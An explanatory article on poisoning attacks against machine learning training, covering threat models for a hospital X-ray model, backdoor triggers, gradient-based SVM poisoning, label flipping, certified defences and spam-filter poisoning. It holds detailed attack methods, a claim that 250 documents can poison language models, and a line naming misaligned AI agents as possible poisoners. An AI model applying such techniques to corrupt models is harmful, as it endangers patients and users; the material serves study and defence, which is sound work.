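# Poisoning and other attacks on machine learning training, and why privacy evaluations often assume clean training

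## Who can interfere with training, and what clean training means

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm changes the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of records. Anyone who can alter the records, the algorithm or the weights during this process can change what the finished model does. Doing so deliberately is called a training-time attack. The first known attack, in 2006, misled a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

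Models retain traces of the records they were trained on. A privacy evaluation measures how much somebody can find out about those records from the trained model, and many evaluations assume that nobody tampered with training. If an adversary did, these evaluations can understate what the adversary is able to learn. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Truth Serum* that research on poisoning and research on privacy had run separately for years.

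### One model, from the scanner to the ward

In November 2025, a working group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organizations, named model poisoning and data corruption as threats to AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026). Suppose a group of hospitals wants a model to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) identified who could tamper with such a system and where. Their scenarios combine experimental results with knowledge of hospital routine, and none describes a recorded incident.

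The first stage is collection, when technicians take the images and store them in the hospital's picture archive, from which the developers draw their training set. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators can all add records as part of their ordinary jobs, and Abtahi and colleagues assume that such an insider never touches the training code or the servers. Outsiders can also reach the data. In one scenario involving written records, a group recruits 200 to 500 people to book appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories, which the hospital's transcription software enters into the records as genuine. The estimated cost is between $20,000 and $200,000. Abtahi and colleagues know of no precedent for this and give the scenario their lowest confidence rating.

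Next, each image needs a label, pneumonia or no pneumonia, which might come from radiologists, a contractor, or software that reads old reports. Whoever controls the labels can corrupt the model without changing the images. For a clinical language model, the staff who rate its draft answers can do the same. A dishonest rater may need few ratings to corrupt the model because hospitals adapt such models on small sets, perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 examples.

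The hospitals must also choose starting weights. They can start from random numbers, but developers commonly take a model that somebody else has trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own images. If a vendor supplies that model, the vendor or one of its employees can influence the result before the hospitals contribute anything. Abtahi and colleagues suppose that one compromised vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once.

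The hospitals' own engineers can change the training code, and so can the maintainers of the open-source libraries it loads. If the hospitals outsource the whole job, the contractor controls everything except the data they handed over. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of training data poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note that a customer in this position can still test the returned model's accuracy on records held back from the contractor. This test can catch a model that is inaccurate overall, but it is unlikely to catch one that misbehaves only on inputs the customer never thought to try.

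The last way to interfere with training is through updates to the model. Hospitals that aren't allowed to pool their images can use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends only its changes to the weights to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest site can send any changes it likes, and privacy rules limit how closely the others can inspect them. Members of the public can interfere in a similar way when a model is retrained after release. Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases, all of which relied on the operator continuing to train on new data: users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to misbehave in less than a day in 2016, spammers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone who submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

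The potential attackers are different for the largest language models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, name nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations, and judge that poisoned training data is the main route of attack for all of them.

### Attacks on training and attacks on the finished model

Once radiologists start using the pneumonia model, an outsider can only send it inputs and study the outputs until someone retrains it. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) called an attack causative if the attacker influences training, and exploratory if the attacker exploits the finished model without changing it. NIST now calls these training-time and deployment-time attacks.

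A spammer who spells "cheap" as "che4p" to get past an existing spam filter is mounting an exploratory attack. In a causative attack that Barreno and colleagues describe, the spammer first sends harmless messages that contain the same words as a planned sales pitch in a different order. A filter that uses only individual words cannot distinguish these messages from the pitch. If its owner retrains it on the harmless messages, the later pitch gets through.

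Vassilev and colleagues place privacy attacks at the deployment stage. Their diagram for predictive models, which classify or forecast, connects these attacks only to the ability to query the model, though their index for generative models includes backdoor poisoning among the routes to a privacy breach. Earlier, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, had sketched a causative privacy attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. The attacker adds malicious PDFs with the marks of a particular author to the training set, then checks whether the trained detector flags other files with those marks, which may reveal something about who wrote the files in the training set. Few researchers pursued this idea. When Tramèr and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, the poisoning attacks they cited aimed to cause wrong predictions,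 and existing training-time attacks on individuals' privacy assumed a stronger adversary, such as one who controls the code or sends malicious updates throughout training.

### Forms of training-time attack

NIST calls any adversarial interference during training a "poisoning attack". In data poisoning, the adversary controls some of the training records. In model poisoning, the adversary tampers with the weights or the training process. Some data poisoners cannot choose labels because a radiologist or an antivirus program assigns them afterwards. Researchers call these attacks "clean-label" because every poisoned record has the label an honest expert would give it.

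An indiscriminate attack makes the model less accurate overall. An angry employee who swaps the labels on thousands of X-rays could make the pneumonia model wrong so often that doctors stop using it. Ordinary accuracy checks usually detect this kind of damage.

A targeted attack changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs. The employee might add a few altered images so that the model misses pneumonia in one particular patient, without changing its accuracy on other patients.

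In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the employee could paste a small white square into the corner of some images of diseased lungs and label them healthy. The model would learn to associate the square with the "healthy" label, and anyone could later add the square to a scan to make the model miss the disease.

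Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs, since somebody has to insert the trigger. Some of the hospital scenarios do not fit that description. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a model that misses pneumonia in patients of a certain demographic group. Membership in the group acts as the trigger, so nobody has to insert one. NIST's category of subpopulation poisoning, a targeted attack on everyone who shares certain features, fits this case better.

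The terminology is also inconsistent. Tramèr and colleagues treat "indiscriminate" and "availability" attacks as the same thing. Barreno and colleagues separate how many inputs an attack affects from whether it blocks legitimate ones, so misleading a filter into blocking a single business message counts as a targeted availability attack.

### What a threat model states

These labels indicate how dangerous an attack is only if we also specify the attacker. Barreno and colleagues define a threat model as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities. For training-time attacks, it helps to split this profile into goal, knowledge, access and budget.

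An attacker may aim to cause errors, disrupt service or obtain private information. Abtahi and colleagues consider several motives for an attack in a hospital: harm to particular groups of patients, sabotage, commercial rivalry, ideology and personal gain.

An adversary's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the adversary knows the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where the adversary knows almost nothing and can at most submit queries. Most realistic cases fall between the two. For example, an adversary who knows which learning algorithm the hospitals use and has a similar set of X-rays can train a substitute model and practise the attack on it. Cinà and colleagues add that some attacks work only if the adversary knows in advance the exact input that the model should get wrong. Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate what attackers know because, as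 Biggio and colleagues explain, a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

In describing an adversary's access, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control over training data, labels, model parameters, source code and test inputs from the ability only to send queries. An outsider usually cannot edit an existing training database but may be able to add new entries. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) makes this point about the public collections from which developers gather malware samples. Access can also change over time, as in *Truth Serum*, where the adversary adds records once, before training, and can only query the model afterwards.

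An attacker's budget covers both records and computing power, and researchers disagree about how to count records. Barreno and colleagues ask what fraction of the training data the attacker controls. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the fraction is misleading, because 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough in both small and large datasets in the studies they reviewed. Much of their evidence on images comes from general photograph benchmarks, so the figure for X-rays is uncertain, but Banerjee and Aarne cite a similar result for language models, where 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes. It seems safest to report both the number of poisoned records and the fraction. In a pool of a million images from 50 hospitals, 250 poisoned images make up 0.025%. If they all came from one hospital that contributed 20,000 images, they make up more than 1% of its share, and an auditor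 working there is far more likely to find one.

Computing power matters most for privacy attacks, because some of them require the adversary to train many shadow models, stand-ins that show how a model behaves with and without a given record. In *SoK*, a review of formal privacy definitions, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) found that most put no limit on the adversary's resources.

A threat model for the pneumonia system might describe a technician who wants to know whether a certain politician's X-ray was in the training set. The technician knows the general type of model but not its weights, can add up to 50 images to the archive without colleagues noticing, can later query the model, and can rent a few graphics processors. Many privacy evaluations consider this kind of adversary, but without the ability to add images.

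### What an adversary can learn about the records

The technician's question is an example of membership inference, deciding whether a given record (the target record) was in a model's training data. This can do harm when membership itself is sensitive. For example, if the hospitals trained only on patients with a particular infectious disease, a correct "yes" reveals the patient's diagnosis.

In attribute inference, the adversary knows part of a record and uses the model to infer a missing field. For example, someone who knows a few of a colleague's answers to a confidential survey could learn the answers the colleague meant to keep private.

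Training data extraction reveals the most, because the adversary recovers the content of the training records. A language model that has memorized a credit card number may output it to a stranger, who can then use it to make purchases.

Formal definitions turn each of these into a guessing game between an adversary and a challenger who trains the model. The harm from a correct guess depends mostly on the dataset. For example, learning that someone was in a study of a rare disease reveals far more about them than learning that they were in a dataset of everyone who ever had a chest X-ray.

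### The conditions for a clean training process

A training process is clean if no adversary has influenced any part of it. That breaks down into five conditions:

- Honest data: nobody has added, altered or removed records or labels in order to steer the model.
- Honest code: the training program and the libraries it loads do what the developers think they do.
- Honest starting weights: the weights are random, or they come from someone who planted nothing in them.
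- Honest randomness: nobody has rigged the random numbers that decide, for instance, the order in which the algorithm sees the records.
- Honest updates: every participant in joint training computes its contribution as agreed, and later retraining meets the same conditions as the first round.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The hospitals might inspect every image and then fine-tune a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that lowers a model's accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the randomness. Training can also run correctly on poisoned data. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties train a model together without showing one another their data, can ensure that everyone carries out the steps correctly. But a party that follows the protocol can still supply poisoned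 records, and Tramèr and colleagues argue against relying on such protocols for this reason.

Which conditions a developer can vouch for depends on how the training is organized. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What the developer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on collected data | The training process, including random starting weights | Data from outside sources |
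| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | The fine-tuning process | Outside data and the starting weights |
| Outsourcing the training | The data, and a held-back test set | Code, starting weights and randomness |

Training data can contain errors even when no one has tampered with it. Two radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow, or a tired clerk may tick the wrong box. Such errors are called label noise, and training with many of them still counts as clean because no adversary chose them. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave flaws that arise without an adversary out of their taxonomy. The distinction matters because accidental errors tend to scatter over the whole dataset, whereas a poisoner picks the records that will do the most damage and so may need far fewer of them.

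Nobody can tell from a single record whether an error was accidental or deliberate. If clinicians mislabel one image in a hundred, a million-image archive contains 10,000 honest mistakes, and 250 deliberate ones would barely raise the error rate. Having a second clinician check every label would not catch clean-label poisoning, because the labels on those samples are correct. Abtahi and colleagues likewise criticise hospital data monitoring in general for checking for mislabelling and technical faults but missing carefully crafted samples.

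## Poisoning a support vector machine

A poisoner who wants to find the most damaging training point has to predict how the model will respond to it. This is hard for most models but easier for a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier long used in spam filtering and malware detection, because a short set of equations describes the result of its training. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used these equations to design harmful training points. Other researchers have since used them to prove limits on the harm such points can do.

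### The margin and the constant C

An SVM sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. In its simplest form, it computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of numbers describing the input, w is a list of weights, one for each number, and b is a constant. A positive score means class +1, and the boundary between the classes is where the score is zero.

Many boundaries may separate the two classes in the training data. Training an SVM finds the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The points at this distance are the support vectors. Moving any other point does not change the boundary, provided the point stays outside the margin.

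Suppose the training data are six points on a line, with negatives at −3, −2 and −1 and positives at 1, 2 and 3. The boundary is 0 and the support vectors are −1 and 1. An attacker adds a point at 0.8 and falsely labels it negative. A hard-margin SVM has to put every training point on the side that matches its label, so the boundary must fit between 0.8 and 1. It moves to 0.9, and the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The SVM now misclassifies any true positive between 0 and 0.9.

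If the attacker had chosen 1.5 instead, no boundary would have satisfied all the labels. Real data often have this problem even without an attacker, so practical SVMs use a soft margin, which permits violations at a cost. The cost of each point is its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the point's label. It is zero for points on the correct side and outside the margin, and it grows steadily as a point moves further in the wrong direction. Training minimizes

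½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

The first term favours a wide margin. The constant C sets the price of violations, and it also caps the weight of any one training point. As Biggio and colleagues explain, w is a weighted sum of the training points:

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ between 0 and C

Points outside the margin have a weight α of zero, points that violate it have weight C, and support vectors on its edge have weights in between. In the hard-margin example, the two original support vectors have weights of 0.5. After the attack, separating the false point from the positive at 1 would require weights of 50 on both. If C is 1, no weight can exceed 1, so the boundary moves only to 0.5 and the SVM classifies the false point as positive despite its label.

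However, C limits only α, and the point's effect on w also depends on x. If the attacker places the false negative at 10 and C is still 1, the best solution is w = 0 and b = −1, so the SVM classifies every input as negative.

To draw curved boundaries, an SVM replaces the dot product with a kernel, a function K(x, z) that measures the similarity of two inputs. A kernel equals the dot product of the inputs after they are mapped to a richer set of features, which the SVM never has to compute. The score becomes f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b. The linear kernel is the plain dot product. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ.

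### An optimization problem with two levels

The attacker in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* adds one point, xₚ, with a label yₚ chosen in advance, and looks for the position that does the most harm. To measure harm, the attacker collects a separate validation set from the same source as the training data. The problem then has two levels:

- Outer level: choose xₚ to maximize the total hinge loss on the validation set.
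- Inner level: the SVM that produces this loss is the one the learner gets by training on the original data plus xₚ.

The attacker chooses the poison point xₚ to maximize the trained model's loss on clean data, knowing that the learner will minimize loss on training data that include xₚ. Hinge loss suits the attacker better than an error count because it changes gradually as xₚ moves. A small shift usually leaves the error count unchanged, so the attacker can't use it to tell where to move xₚ next.

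Mathematicians call this bilevel optimization. It is hard because the attacker must retrain the model to evaluate each candidate position, and an image with hundreds of pixels has too many possible positions to try them all. The attacker can use the same formulation for other goals, including privacy attacks, by replacing validation loss with a measure of how clearly the model reveals whether a target record was in the training data.

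### Following the gradient

The attacker starts by copying a real data point and flipping its label. They then retrain the SVM with this point included, find the direction in which moving the point would raise the validation loss fastest (the gradient), move it a short distance that way, and repeat until the loss stops rising appreciably. Finding the gradient is the difficult step, because each move also changes the trained SVM.

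The hard-margin example shows why the change is predictable. As long as the false negative point lies between −1 and 1, it and the positive point at 1 are the support vectors, and the boundary is halfway between them. Moving the false point by 0.02 therefore moves the boundary by 0.01, which can be calculated without retraining the model. Once the false point passes below −1, the true negative point at −1 replaces it as a support vector, and the false point has no effect.

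In a soft-margin SVM, every training point belongs to one of three groups: points outside the margin with weight 0, violators with weight C, and support vectors on the edge, which form a set S. The solution is optimal if these weights are correct and two further conditions hold:

f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i in S

Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ = 0

Now the attacker moves xₚ very slightly, so that no point changes group. The conditions must still hold after the move. Weights outside S stay at 0 or C, so only b and the weights in S can adjust. Suppose the poison violates the margin, as a mislabelled point often does, and therefore has weight C. Let d stand for the rate of change as one coordinate of xₚ increases. Differentiating the two conditions gives

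Σⱼ∈S yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) dαⱼ + db = −C yₚ dK(xᵢ, xₚ) for every i in S

Σⱼ∈S yⱼ dαⱼ = 0

The right-hand side of the first equation reflects how moving the poison disturbs the score of each support vector, and the left-hand side contains the adjustments that cancel the disturbance. The equations are linear, and there are as many of them as unknowns, so the attacker can normally solve for every dαⱼ and db. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov took this technique from earlier work on updating an SVM with little computation when new data arrive.

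The score of a validation point xₖ then changes at the rate

df(xₖ) = C yₚ dK(xₖ, xₚ) + Σⱼ∈S yⱼ K(xₖ, xⱼ) dαⱼ + db

The first term is the direct effect of moving the poison, and the rest is the effect of retraining. If a validation point xₖ has a positive hinge loss, its loss changes at the rate −yₖ df(xₖ). The attacker adds these rates over the validation set to get one coordinate of the gradient, then repeats the calculation for the other coordinates.

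The equations hold only while the three groups stay the same, so the attack takes small steps and recomputes the SVM after each one. The attack can also stall if the poison point moves outside the margin on the side that matches its false label, because its weight and the gradient then fall to zero. Even when the search succeeds, it finds only a local maximum, a position that no small shift can improve.

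The method works with different kernels because the position of the poison enters the gradient only through dK. For the linear kernel, the derivative of K(xᵢ, xₚ) with respect to xₚ is xᵢ. For the RBF kernel it is 2γ K(xᵢ, xₚ)(xᵢ − xₚ). To use another kernel, an attacker only needs to substitute its derivative. The attack changes the input itself, such as the brightness of a pixel. Earlier attacks on kernel methods could only construct a harmful point among the transformed features, and the attacker had no practical way to produce an input that matched it.

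With a linear kernel, the attacker also has to limit how far the point can move. The dot product grows without bound as xₚ moves away from the other data, so the validation loss has no maximum for the search to reach. In a test on two clouds of points in a plane, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov confined the poison point to a square, and the linear attack moved it straight to a corner. The RBF attack needed no such limit, because a very distant point has almost no similarity to the real data and so has almost no influence on the scores around it.

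### One altered digit among a hundred

The main experiment in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The task was to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. For each pair, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images, gave the attacker 500 validation images, and measured the error on MNIST's test images.

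In the runs shown in the paper, adding a single image to the training data raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an ordinary digit given a false label. The attack then blurred the digit towards the class on that label, and the final image did much more damage than the original digit. In one run, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. In another, the bottom of a 9 grew rounder, like that of an 8.

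These figures overstate what one record can usually do. A single image is about 1% of such a small training set, whereas the full MNIST training set has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Biggio and colleagues also later explained that each run was the best of five attempts from different starting points. When they averaged over random training sets without picking the best start, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error, and the results varied widely between training sets.

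The attacker in these tests also knew every training record and chose the label of the added record. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov present this as a worst case. They did not test an attacker who has only similar data or who cannot choose the label.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticized evaluations that used heavily reduced versions of MNIST. They ran four newer attacks on undefended linear SVMs across several datasets, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, by about 9 on Dogfish (a set of dog and fish photographs), and by more than 30 on the Enron collection of spam and legitimate emails.

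The four attacks performed similarly on most of the datasets, so the choice of attack does not explain the differences, which Suya and colleagues attribute to the data. Poisoning does less harm when the two classes are far apart, when each class is tightly grouped, and when the rules for valid inputs tightly limit what the attacker can add. They proved this for idealized bell-shaped data and found that the same properties largely explain the results on real datasets. An SVM's accuracy before an attack is a poor guide to how well it resists poisoning. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, which made the remaining ones easier to classify, the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 percentage points.

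### Attacks that only flip labels

Some attackers can change only labels, like a user of a shared spam filter who mislabels messages. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, studies an attacker who knows the whole training set and can flip a limited number of its labels.

The problem still has two levels, but the attacker now chooses a set of labels to flip instead of a position. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200. Finding the worst set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, so Xiao and colleagues used approximate methods. One lets labels take fractional values, follows a gradient like the one in the 2012 attack, and then flips the labels that changed most. Another builds groups of flips that do more damage together. It often did the most damage, but took much longer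 to run.

In a test on artificial data with a curved boundary, an attack that flipped 20 of the 200 training labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. The most damaging of ten random sets of 20 flips raised it only to about 6%. Xiao and colleagues then took 500-record samples from five real datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, their attacks brought the error close to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, in many cases. Simple strategies, such as flipping random labels or those nearest the boundary, barely raised it to 30%.

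Earlier theoretical work recommended kernels with bounded values, such as the RBF kernel, as protection against corrupted data. These kernels limit the influence of a distant added point, but a label-flipping attacker doesn't move any points. An RBF kernel can even increase the harm, because a curved boundary fits false labels more easily than a straight one. On artificial data that a straight line could separate, the most harmful set of 20 flips raised the error to 10% with a linear kernel and to about 16% with an RBF kernel.

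An attacker who wants to change only one prediction may not need to flip a tenth or a fifth of all labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) estimated the smallest number of flips that would let some linear classifier fit all the altered labels and also give the attacker's preferred answer for one chosen input. In one case, two flips were enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4.

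This definition favours the attacker, since the learner may not choose the classifier the attacker has in mind. Gupta and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels and training real classifiers. On the handwritten digits, they flipped an average of 11 labels out of 1,404, and the attack succeeded for only 17% of the chosen inputs. On eight of their 15 datasets, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but it changed between 13% and 32% of the labels. The two-flip example therefore shows how few label flips an attack might need in a favourable case, but a reliable attack of this kind needs far more.

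### Bounding the damage after filtering

One defence is to delete suspicious points before training. Testing such a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better, untried attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an upper bound on the loss that any attacker could cause by adding a given amount of poison. Their defender deletes points too far from the centre of their class and trains a classifier on the rest, which in their tests was an SVM.

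They derive the ceiling in four steps:

1. Replace the loss on new data with the loss on the clean training data. The two should be close if the dataset is large and the model does not overfit.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned points that get past the filter. Hinge loss is never negative, so the total can only go up.
3. Note that the learner picks the model that minimizes this total. The worst case is the poison that makes even the minimum as large as possible.
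4. Let the attacker choose the poison after seeing the model. This can only help the attacker, so the result is still a ceiling.

The last step makes the calculation manageable. Once the model is known, the attacker does best by putting every poisoned point at the single worst position that the filter allows. If the poison amounts to a fraction ε of the clean data, the ceiling is

(average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest hinge loss of any point the filter allows)

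This holds for any model, so the defender can search for the model that gives the lowest ceiling. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst allowed point and adjusting the model to it. The points it finds form an actual attack, and the damage from that attack shows how close the ceiling is to what an attacker can achieve.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested two kinds of filter. One used the true centres of the classes, which no real defender would know. The other calculated the centres from the data, including the poisoned points.

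| Dataset | Class centres used by the filter | Poison added | Highest test error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | True | 30% | 4% or less |
| Dogfish photographs | True | 30% | 4% or less |
| IMDB reviews | True | 3% | 23%, up from 12% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | Calculated from poisoned data | 30% | 40%, up from 1% |
| Dogfish photographs | Calculated from poisoned data | 30% | 22%, up from 1% |

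For the two image datasets, the certified ceilings with true centres were 7% and 10%, not far above the damage the attacks caused. The IMDB result is more worrying. Adding 750 false reviews to 25,000 real ones nearly doubled the error in telling positive reviews from negative ones, to 23%, even though every false review passed a filter that used the true centres. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives the attacker a lot of freedom in constructing false reviews. The gap between attack and ceiling was also wide for text, so a stronger attack may be possible.

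The realistic filter failed on images because the poison also corrupted the filter. With enough false points, the attacker can shift the calculated centre of a class until the filter accepts points it would otherwise have deleted. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets at 5% poison or less.

The ceilings are approximate because they depend on the first step and on the assumption that the filter removes little useful clean data. Calculating them also requires a clean dataset, so the method can help a developer choose a filter but cannot certify a training set that may already contain poison. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers have since defeated many filters of this general kind by designing their poison around a particular defence.

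### Exact certificates for kernel models

More recent work often certifies individual predictions by proving that no attacker who flips up to a given number of labels can change an input's predicted class. Such a certificate is exact if that number is the true limit, and incomplete if the true limit may be higher. The score behind the prediction can still change, so these certificates do not limit what poisoning might reveal about the training records.

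*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents the first such certificate for SVMs with kernels. Sabanayagam and colleagues replaced the inner level of the two-level problem, training the SVM, with its optimality conditions. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had used these conditions to follow a gradient to a local maximum. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead used them to form a single problem with yes-or-no variables, which record the labels the attacker flips and the group each training point falls into. A standard solver can then find the worst case exactly.

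The method also applies to very wide neural networks. As a network's layers become wider, training it with hinge loss gives results that approach those of an SVM with the neural tangent kernel. The certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

The main obstacle is computing time, which can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues worked with graphs, such as research papers linked by citations, with only 10 or 20 labeled items per class. On one citation graph with 20 labels in total, 86% of a standard graph network's predictions were guaranteed against one flipped label, and 47% against three.

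Those percentages assume that the attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set. If the attacker could choose a different set for each input, four flips would leave no prediction guaranteed for any of the networks tested on this graph. With one set for all inputs, more than 40% of predictions remained guaranteed for each network in the comparison. Assuming one set is closer to a real attack, since the developer trains the model once.

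Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a way to certify much larger datasets by choosing a very small C. They use an SVM without the offset b. If C is small enough, every training point reaches the maximum weight, whatever the labels are. The inner training problem then disappears, because the attacker can no longer change the weights. The prediction for an input t depends only on the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ K(t, xᵢ)

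This is a vote in which each training point is weighted by its similarity to t. With two classes, the best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current answer until the sign changes. Counting these flips gives an exact certificate.

For the six points on a line, any C up to 1/36 is small enough. Multiplying each point's label by its position and adding the results gives 12. Flipping the label at 3 reduces the sum to 6, and also flipping the one at −3 reduces it to 0. A third flip makes the sum negative, so an attacker must flip half the labels to reverse the predictions.

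On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method could still certify some correct predictions after up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. An earlier approach could certify none beyond 500. That approach divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. A flipped label can therefore affect only one vote, but the approach has to assume that one flip is always enough to change it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many flips each model could withstand. With a related kernel method, they could guarantee the typical correct prediction against 219 flips using 10 parts, compared with 173 using 1,000 parts.

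A small C can reduce accuracy on clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy remained competitive. A more serious limitation is that the certificate covers only labels. The SVM used features from a network trained on the images without labels, and the guarantee assumes that no attacker has altered those images.

Certificates for altered inputs are harder to obtain. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers SVMs with kernels when the attacker changes the features of training points, but it relaxes the two-level problem to make it solvable, so its guarantees are incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact guarantees for models trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train most neural networks, by writing every training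 step into one large optimization problem. These guarantees hold only for one set of starting weights and one order of the data, so they no longer apply if an attacker changes either.

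## Poisoning other learners, from spam filters to language models

The constant C limits how much one false record can change a support vector machine. Other types of model have different limits, or none, so a record that barely affects one can ruin another. The number of false records an attacker needs depends largely on how many honest records affect the part of the model the attacker wants to change. If all of them do, the attacker usually needs a sizeable share of the data, but if hardly any do, a few hundred false records may be enough, even in a very large dataset.

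### Detectors that store an average

The simplest thing a model can learn is a mean. If 99 records have a mean of 0, adding one with a value of 10 raises the mean to 0.1, and adding one with a value of 1,000 instead raises it to 10. Each record has a hundredth of the weight, but nothing limits its value, so a single record can move the mean to any number.

Some anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm at unusual inputs, store the mean of past inputs and flag anything more than a distance r from it. This stops the crude attack, because if r is 1, the detector flags the value of 10 and leaves it out of the mean. But the attacker can send a value of 1, which is just within the limit, and the mean moves to 0.01. The detector now accepts anything up to 1.01, so the attacker sends 1.01, and the mean moves to 0.02.

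Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far these small shifts can add up. Let D be the distance the mean has moved, measured in multiples of r, after the attacker has sent i points. If the detector works with a fixed number n of points and forgets an old one whenever a new one arrives, then

D = i/n

If it starts with n points and never forgets any, each new point counts for less than the one before, and

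D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker has to move the mean to 9 to get the value of 10 accepted. With n = 100, this takes 900 points against the forgetful detector and more than 800,000 against the one that never forgets. But the second detector also adapts very slowly when normal traffic changes.

The formula for the forgetful detector holds on average if the detector discards a random point, and it also holds if the detector subtracts a copy of the current mean. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point closest to the new one, which keeps the stored points more varied. In their simulations, the mean still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

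These results assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Honest inputs pull the mean back towards its original position, and the pull gets stronger as the mean moves away. Suppose the attacker sends a fraction ν of the inputs. Each of these pushes the mean by r/n, and each honest input pulls it back by an average of Dr/n. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the mean never moves further than

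D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by about 0.05r, however long the attack lasts. This assumes the detector keeps accepting honest inputs. If the mean moves far enough for the detector to reject some of them, honest inputs pull the mean back less strongly, so Kloft and Laskov recommend that operators stop updating the detector when false alarms exceed a set rate.

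They applied the formula to real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. To make the detector accept one of these attacks, an adversary would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type. In a simulation of the attack type with the highest threshold, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The analysis assumes the adversary always knows the exact position of the mean, so a real one would probably need more traffic. Even 5.5% of a busy site's traffic would be hard to generate.

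### Spam filters that score words

A spam filter can be much easier to poison because few emails bear on any one word. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular free filter. For each word, SpamBayes calculates the share of spam emails that contain it, s, and the share of legitimate emails that contain it, h. The word's raw score is

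s / (s + h)

A score near 1 suggests spam, and one near 0 suggests a legitimate email. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a message into an overall score. It labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

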